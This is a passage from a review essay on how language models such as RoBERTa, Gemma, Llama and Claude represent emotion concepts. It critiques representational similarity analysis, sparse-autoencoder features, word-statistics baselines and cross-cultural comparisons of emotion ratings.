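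The small number of stories may explain part of the remaining gap to 0.66. Nine stories can cover at most nine of the 100 topics, so the vectors for two emotions may differ because their stories are about different topics. Arousal accounts for less variation than valence, so this noise can hide arousal more easily.

The result for arousal also depends on the list of emotions. When Hollowell repeated the component analysis on random sets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component in two out of three sets, and the median correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43. He uses this to explain why another 2026 study, which used 27 emotions, found no single component for arousal in three other models. Although his original correlation was almost equal to Claude's, Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because the match depended on the list and appeared only in later layers. Li and colleagues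 also used only 27 emotions, few of them calm, so RoBERTa's weak result for arousal may be due as much to the list as to the model.

Even the details of the computation can change the vectors. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) extracted vectors from nine small models using activations from either text generation or text comprehension. The generation method separated 20 emotions better. In a follow-up, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), Jeong traced the difference to the method, settings within the generation method, and the numerical precision at which the model ran. The advantage of generation held for the original settings but not in general.

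### Distances from classifiers

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, built dissimilarity matrices from the GoEmotions comments that Li and colleagues had used for their prompts. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in each comment, and kept the activations for comments that the model labelled correctly. For every pair of emotions in every layer, they trained a simple classifier on the activations to tell the two emotions apart, and used its accuracy on other comments as the distance between them. Two emotions with the same activations are about 0.5 apart, and two that the classifier always separates are 1 apart.

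Choi and Weber then placed the emotions on a flat map that reproduces these distances as well as possible. They compared it with a map whose axes are human ratings of valence and arousal for the same words. Because distances do not fix a map's orientation, they first rotated and rescaled the model's map to fit the human one. The quality of the fit is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps between matching points) / (sum of squared distances from the human map's centre)

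Rotation and rescaling improve the fit even for unrelated maps. Choi and Weber corrected for this with a permutation test that shuffled the emotion names 2,000 times and refitted the map each time. The human ratings covered 17 of the 28 GoEmotions categories (27 emotions and "neutral"). Mistral-7B had enough correct answers for only 16 categories, so its comparison used fewer than 17.

The fit was significant in 36 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers, 34 of Llama-3-70B-Instruct's 80, and 17 of Mistral-7B's 32, including Mistral's last 14. At a threshold of p < .05, chance would produce about two significant layers in each of the smaller models and four in Llama. But neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a chance fit in one is likely to recur in the next. Gemma's 36 layers are therefore not 36 independent confirmations. Applying each shuffle to all layers at once, as one can for all neurons,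 would give a single p-value for the whole model.

The distances are very noisy. The rarest emotions had about 100 correctly labelled comments, which leaves about 40 to test a classifier on a pair of emotions. If the true accuracy is 0.93, the measured value will typically be off by about 0.04. In Gemma-2-9B, average accuracy was above 0.9 in every layer, so errors of this size can easily change the order of the distances. But noise usually hides a match rather than creating one, and Choi and Weber also found broad alignment with cosine distances.

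Valence and arousal explain only part of the arrangement. Gemma-2-9B's 20 emotions varied along about 17 effective dimensions, compared with 19 if all the emotions were equally far apart. A two-dimensional map can therefore match human ratings and still leave out most of the differences between emotions in the model.

Choi and Weber also found that the emotions form a V, with neutral at the bottom and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the arms. Human ratings have a similar shape, because very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions tend to be more arousing than mild ones. A unit that only separates intense emotions from neutral ones could therefore appear to match arousal.

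### Features from sparse autoencoders

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, object to using single neurons. They cite Li and colleagues' finding that different groups of neurons encode different attributes, but point out that single neurons are typically polysemantic and therefore hard to interpret. They used sparse autoencoder features instead.

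A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's vector x as a weighted sum of learned directions:

x ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + z_Lf_L

The directions f₁ to f_L are the features, and z₁ to z_L are their activities. There are many more features than entries in x, and training keeps most activities at zero. This is meant to make each feature respond to one recognisable thing.

Wu and colleagues studied 26 emotions in English and Chinese, using versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For each emotion word, such as "joy", they took words that people associate with it and kept the 10 whose feature activities were most similar to the emotion word's. Every feature that any of these words activated went into that emotion's set, and the 26 sets together formed the "emotion space" of that language.

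Wu and colleagues then trained decision-tree models on the features to predict human valence and arousal ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words, and tested them on held-out words. Features in both the English and Chinese emotion spaces predicted the ratings about as well as all features together, and significantly better than features in neither space. Predictions were better for valence than for arousal, and better within a language than across languages. The paper shows the correlations only in a chart.

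The emotion spaces are very broad. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the English emotion space contains 8,249 of the autoencoder's 16,384 features, or about half. A single emotion's set has about 1,277 features on average. Many of these probably respond to word length, grammar or topics that have little to do with emotion.

The comparison with features outside the emotion spaces is also weaker evidence than it seems. None of the several hundred words used to build the spaces activated these features, so many of the features may hardly respond to single words and would then predict any property of a word poorly. A fairer control would be to build a space in the same way from words for tools or animals, and test whether the emotion features predict valence better than the tool or animal features do.

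Wu and colleagues also reduced the features to three dimensions, all of which correlated with both valence and arousal. But they used the emotion labels to train this reduction, so words for the same emotion were bound to be close together. Since those words tend to be similarly pleasant, training with the labels would by itself produce some correlation with valence.

Adding about 40 selected features per emotion in Gemma, or about four in Llama, made the models' sentences express the intended emotion more strongly, according to a separate emotion classifier. But Wu and colleagues did not test whether features predict the ratings better than single neurons do. Their objection is a good reason to expect features to be easier to interpret, but it does not show that features match human attributes better.

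### What a neuron-level comparison would need

The recent ablation studies by Zheng and colleagues, by Zhao and colleagues, and in *Do LLMs “Feel”?* do not fill this gap, because none of them used human ratings of attributes to choose neurons. Zheng and colleagues found that emotion neurons in the smaller Llama 3.1 model were concentrated in the last few of its 32 layers. The RoBERTa neurons that matched human attributes were in all layers, but the two studies define an emotion neuron so differently that we can learn little about the models from this contrast.

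The stories and ratings from the 2026 studies would make a new comparison stronger than the original. Researchers could average each neuron's activation over stories on shared topics, without training prompts. The latest version of the word list that van der Ben and colleagues used has valence and arousal ratings for 161 of the 171 emotions. Using 161 emotions instead of 27 would make weak matches much easier to tell from chance. In the idealised case where activations and ratings are unrelated and normally distributed, the standard deviation of chance correlations between matrices falls from about 0.10 to about 0.04.

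The smaller Llama 3.1 model has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, about 12 times as many as RoBERTa. Each one multiplies two values, only one of which goes through a function like GELU, so there is no exact equivalent of the value before GELU that Li and colleagues recorded. The product would be the natural value to record because it is what the neuron passes on.

As with RoBERTa, many neurons could match valence without specialising in it, so such a study would also need to test random directions in the same layer as a control.

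## What does a shared structure leave unproved?

Suppose a new study found neurons that match human valence ratings better than random directions do. The neurons would separate the same emotions as the ratings, but they might be responding to something other than pleasantness. The match could also come from simple word statistics, and it might not hold for raters who speak another language.

### Same distances, different features

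Two hypothetical systems read Reddit comments. One estimates how pleasant the writer's emotion is, and the other only counts exclamation marks. The table shows made-up averages for seven emotions.

| Emotion | Pleasantness | Exclamation marks per 100 comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 8.5 | 60 |
| Amusement | 7.5 | 52 |
| Sadness | 3.0 | 20 |
| Remorse | 1.5 | 8 |
| Excitement | 8.0 | 70 |
| Relief | 7.5 | 12 |
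| Anger | 2.0 | 65 |

Kendall's tau between the same two systems can depend on which emotions a researcher compares. For gratitude, amusement, sadness and remorse, the six pairwise distances are in the same order in both systems, so tau is 1. For excitement, relief, sadness and anger, tau is −0.33.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call the misleading match a "mimic effect" and the dependence on the chosen items a "modulation effect". They give the example of one system that represents how shiny objects are and another that represents their shape. Balloons and light bulbs are alike in both shininess and shape, and dogs differ from light bulbs in both, so the two systems can have nearly the same dissimilarity matrix.

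Partial correlation can remove the influence of a correlated attribute only if someone has thought of that attribute and measured it. A large collection of comments has far more potentially correlated attributes than anyone could list.

### Networks that rely on a single pixel

Dujmović and colleagues tested whether the mimic effect occurs in real neural networks. They took photographs from ten categories, such as dogs and ships, and added to each one a pixel whose position revealed its category. They arranged the positions so that categories an ordinary network treated as similar had pixels close together.

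Networks trained on these photographs relied entirely on the pixel, classifying perfectly when it was present and at chance when it was missing. Yet on photographs with the pixel, their dissimilarity matrices matched the ordinary network's about as well as two ordinary networks' matrices match each other. When the distances between pixels were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances, the match was much weaker.

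A second experiment replaced the ordinary network with recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques, which had seen 3,200 images from eight categories. Networks that relied on a small white patch matched these recordings as well as networks trained on unaltered images did.

In both experiments, the researchers had designed the confound to fit the target matrix, and such a fit is unlikely to arise by accident. So in a further test, they ignored the brain data when placing the pixels and followed only the natural grouping of the categories. They placed pixels for living things closer to each other than to pixels for inanimate objects, and pixels for faces closer to each other than to pixels for bodies. The resulting networks matched scans of human visual cortex as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. The match was significantly weaker when the pixels were placed at random.

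Most emotions are clearly pleasant or unpleasant, so a list of them tends to split into two groups. A neuron that responds to swearing, sentence length or exclamation marks could match human ratings of valence if that feature differs more between the two groups than within them. The neuron would not need to follow the ratings closely within each group.

Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show that confounds produced any published result. They still recommend RSA for testing a matrix built from a clear hypothesis, but consider it risky when both matrices come from complex systems. Li and colleagues' comparison falls between these cases. Each attribute matrix represents one property that people rated, so its meaning is fairly clear, but the neuron's matrix could reflect any property of the training comments.

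The remedy is to choose items for which the competing explanations predict different distances. In the example, quiet relief and loud anger would reveal the system that counts exclamation marks. The Tylenol messages in the study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked this way, because only the dose varied.

A large dataset alone does not solve the problem. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) simulated similarity judgements from each of several candidate models, then tested whether the usual evaluation could identify the model that had produced them. The evaluation identified the correct model less than 80% of the time, even with judgements on millions of triplets of items.

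### Features that RSA can miss

RSA can also fail to detect a feature that a system uses. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that answers two yes/no questions about its input with perfect accuracy. The easy question requires only a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one requires a more complicated calculation. In the layer just before the output, the answer to the easy question explained over 50% of the variation in activations, and the answer to the hard one explained only about 5%.

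According to RSA, this network was very similar to networks that computed only the easy feature, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which first reported this line of experiments, includes a more extreme case in which two networks that both computed whether sums were odd or even looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple features.

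Lampinen and colleagues give two main reasons. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more of the variation. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap between the easy and hard features narrowed. Networks can also compute a hard feature in several incompatible ways, so two networks can solve the same problem with different internal patterns.

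Pleasantness may be an easy feature for a language model and fairness a hard one. If so, a weak match with fairness would be poor evidence that the model makes little use of fairness. Scanning single neurons might not help, because in Lampinen and colleagues' network, even units that carried information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one.

Ablation does not fully solve this problem either. Researchers usually switch off neurons they have found with a method such as RSA, so they don't test the neurons that the method missed. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong intervention on one mechanism can overwhelm the others and make that mechanism look like the only one.

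### Replies in defence of RSA

Some philosophers would deny that a mimic effect is a mistake. On a holistic view of meaning, a concept gets its content from its relations to other concepts, so two systems with the same distances between emotions represent them in the same way by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the distances depend on which items researchers choose. On the holistic view, the exclamation-mark counter would share the pleasantness system's emotion concepts for one list of four emotions but not for another. The view also leaves out how a system arrives at its distances, which is often what researchers want to know.

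Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, one of the method's inventors, and Jörn Diedrichsen offer another defence in a 2019 review that Dujmović and colleagues discuss. They treat RSA's loss of detail as useful, because later stages of processing may depend only on the distances between patterns, in which case it doesn't matter which neurons produce them. Dujmović and colleagues accept this point about neurons, but object that RSA also discards which properties of the input produced the distances. A later layer could use the number of exclamation marks in place of pleasantness to separate gratitude and amusement from sadness and remorse, but this would fail on an angry comment with many exclamation marks.

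Lampinen and colleagues criticise RSA but still consider it useful. Their two-feature network looked like the easy-feature networks because it shares a computation with them. They suggest that brains and models may often agree because only some solutions are efficient or learnable. A less favourable explanation is that the same easy features dominate every system's activations.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out when RSA scores can be trusted in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically. Many different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs. When the researchers moved at random among such sets, the correlation between similarity matrices often changed unpredictably, even though the networks still computed the same function. The correlation reliably reflected function only under constraints that allowed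 a single similarity matrix.

Researchers could look for constraints on how a language model arranges emotions by training several copies from different random starting weights. If all copies arrange the 27 emotions in the same way, the arrangement probably depends on the text and training method rather than chance.

### How much simple word statistics explain

A model may not need much processing to produce a match, even one that reflects emotion words rather than punctuation. A word embedding such as GloVe derives each word's vector from the words that often appear near it. Kelly and Chrysikou, in *Distinctive Features of Emotion Concepts*, note that emotion words tend to occur with other highly emotional words, so these vectors should contain some information about emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues expected simpler representations to show a geometry like Claude's, and in Hollowell's replication,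 Gemma's input vectors alone had a correlation of 0.48 with valence.

*Representations of emotion concepts* (Kwon, Wager and Phillips, 2022) measured such a baseline for 58 emotions. 839 people judged how similar pairs of emotions were, and 419 others rated the emotions on 14 features, including valence, physical danger and controllability. The researchers compared the similarity judgements with distances between these ratings, with two versions of word2vec (a simple embedding method from 2013), and with embeddings from GPT-3 (a large language model from 2020).

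| Source of the similarities | Rank correlation with people's judgements |
|---|---|
| word2vec, trained on Google News | 0.34 |
| word2vec, trained on Wikipedia | 0.35 |
| GPT-3 | 0.74 |
| Human ratings on 14 features | 0.79 |

All four correlations were significant at p < .001 in a permutation test that shuffled the emotion names. Even simple word statistics can therefore produce a highly significant match, so significance alone is not evidence of anything richer than word statistics.

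It is more informative to ask how much of a model's match remains after controlling for the baseline. GPT-3's similarities correlated at only 0.33 with those of the Google News version. Applying the formula for partial correlation to the published values gives

(0.74 − 0.34 × 0.33) / √[(1 − 0.34²)(1 − 0.33²)] = 0.71

Almost all of GPT-3's match is therefore independent of what word2vec captures. But GPT-3 also learned from a much wider range of text and represents each word with 12,288 numbers, compared with word2vec's 300. To credit the difference to a richer representation, researchers would need to train the simple embeddings on the same text. They would also need examples where word statistics and meaning disagree, such as "she was no longer afraid", which contains a fear word but describes relief.

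Li and colleagues' scan of single neurons needs its own baseline, because the early comparison with GloVe covered only whole patterns. One could treat each entry of the GloVe vectors as a neuron, test it against all 14 attributes, and compare the share of entries that match with the share of RoBERTa's neurons that do. If 10% of both matched valence, the scan would give no reason to think RoBERTa's neurons capture more than simple word statistics.

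Kwon and colleagues also examined the embeddings' errors and concluded that the embeddings rely too heavily on valence. They reported that the embeddings underestimated the similarity of elation and sadness and overestimated that of horror and terror, but the direction of these errors is probably the reverse. The researchers predicted people's judgements from the embeddings and subtracted each prediction from the actual judgement. Because predictions and judgements correlated at only 0.34, these differences correlate at about √(1 − 0.34²) = 0.94 with the judgements themselves. The most negative differences therefore belong mostly to pairs that people consider very dissimilar, such as elation and sadness, and a negative difference means that the predicted similarity was too high.

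If so, word2vec separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions less than people do. This would make sense, because opposites such as "happy" and "sad" often appear in similar sentences. Simple word statistics would then explain a strong match with valence less well than Kwon and colleagues' conclusion suggests.

### What a text-only model shows about language

Li and colleagues conclude that language is a sufficient, though not the only, way to learn emotion concepts. Their argument is strongest as an existence proof, which needs only one successful model, and that model does not have to work like a brain. RoBERTa has no body or senses, so if it still separates emotions by attributes that people use, and recognises emotions less well without the matching neurons, then it must be possible to learn that knowledge from text. The argument also extends to attributes that seem to depend on experience,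 such as arousal and likeness to a fearful face.

The obvious objection is that RoBERTa, although it lacks direct access to bodily experience, was trained on a great many reports of it. People wrote about racing hearts, sweaty palms and faces going pale, so the text already contains much of what they had learned by feeling and seeing. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly say that models trained on human text presumably also learn concepts such as hunger, fatigue and physical discomfort.

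Li and colleagues' comparison with people blind from birth has the same limit. Blind people can learn from others' descriptions that orange is closer to red than to blue, but only because some people can see. Similarly, RoBERTa's success shows that a learner without a body can acquire emotion concepts from language. It doesn't show that language could have produced these concepts without anyone's bodily experience, or that it helped to form them in the people who wrote the text.

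Researchers could test whether the match depends on descriptions of the body by training two copies of a model. One copy would train on text without sentences about bodily sensations and facial expressions, and the other on ordinary text with random sentences removed to keep the amount equal. If the first copy matched arousal and the six faces as well as the second did, these attributes could be learned from the situations and actions that people associate with emotions. A much weaker match would mean that the original model had relied on descriptions of the body.

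Li and colleagues chose RoBERTa for its balance of performance, stability and openness, and do not claim that models trained in other ways would provide equally strong evidence. They rule out conclusions about emotional feelings, but elsewhere they present the ablation result as a contribution to the debate about whether language helps construct emotional experience. The experiment measured only how accurately a model labels comments, so it is evidence about knowledge of emotions and, at most indirectly, about experience.

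The same caution applies to newer models. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour in Claude that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that depend on the emotion vectors. They stress that the term does not imply subjective experience. The vectors reflect whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in the text, and do not by themselves track any one character's state, including the assistant's. Sofroniew and colleagues add that similar methods could find vectors for many other concepts, including physical soreness and hunger. A vector for grief is no better evidence that Claude grieves than a vector for hunger would be that it is hungry.

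### Whose emotion concepts

Li and colleagues averaged ratings of the 14 attributes from people who all spoke English. A match with these averages cannot show whether a neuron reflects something all people share or something particular to English speakers.

*Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation* (Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips, 2025) measured how much the structure varies between two languages by comparing similarity judgements of 57 emotion concepts from 839 native English speakers and 369 native Korean speakers. The two similarity matrices had a rank correlation of 0.72. Squaring this gives 52% shared variance, which leaves 48% unshared.

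In both languages, emotions clustered by valence, with pleasant ones separate from unpleasant ones. The languages differed mainly in finer relationships. English speakers considered guilt more similar to shame, and awe more similar to joy, than Korean speakers did. Korean speakers gave moderate similarity ratings to some pairs that English speakers considered very different, such as happiness and regret. The closest neighbours of unhappiness included despair and hopelessness in English, and anger and exasperation in Korean.

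The 48% unshared variance includes noise as well as cultural difference, because each pair's average comes from only about 14 or 15 ratings per language. If the averages had a reliability of 0.85 in both groups, even identical concepts would correlate at only about 0.85. The true correlation would then be 0.72 / 0.85 = 0.85, and the unshared variance would fall from 48% to 28%.

Translation may also explain some of the differences between the two languages, because a Korean word can differ slightly in meaning from its English counterpart. The researchers chose the concepts in English, and 25 translators agreed on the Korean word only 66.5% of the time on average, before four bilingual experts settled the final list. Starting from English also left out emotion concepts that exist only in Korean, which could make the two languages look more alike than they are.

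Kwon and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, two models from 2024, in both languages.

| Model and language of the prompt | Correlation with English speakers | Correlation with Korean speakers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, Korean | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5, English | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5, Korean | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Switching the prompts to Korean made both models slightly more similar to Korean speakers and slightly less similar to English speakers. Noise in the human ratings would not produce this pattern, so at least part of the difference between the languages seems to be real. Both models were still closer to English speakers, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to the dominance of English in the training data. Noisier Korean averages could also lower the values in the right-hand column, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

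Emotion concepts also differ among speakers of the same language. Li and colleagues acknowledge "profound individual differences in emotion-concept knowledge", so they trained the prompts only on labels that most raters agreed on. This makes the labels cleaner but limits the comparison to what raters have in common. The ratings are also averages, so a neuron that matches one group's concepts well could still match the ratings poorly.

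Researchers could test how far the result generalises by collecting Korean ratings of the 14 attributes and scanning a model trained mainly on Korean text. Valence would be the most likely attribute to match in both languages. Fairness and relevance to others are harder to predict because they concern relations between people. In the Korean judgements, contempt, envy and jealousy were among the emotions least similar to the rest, whereas in English the least similar emotions were mostly positive ones, such as amusement and relief.
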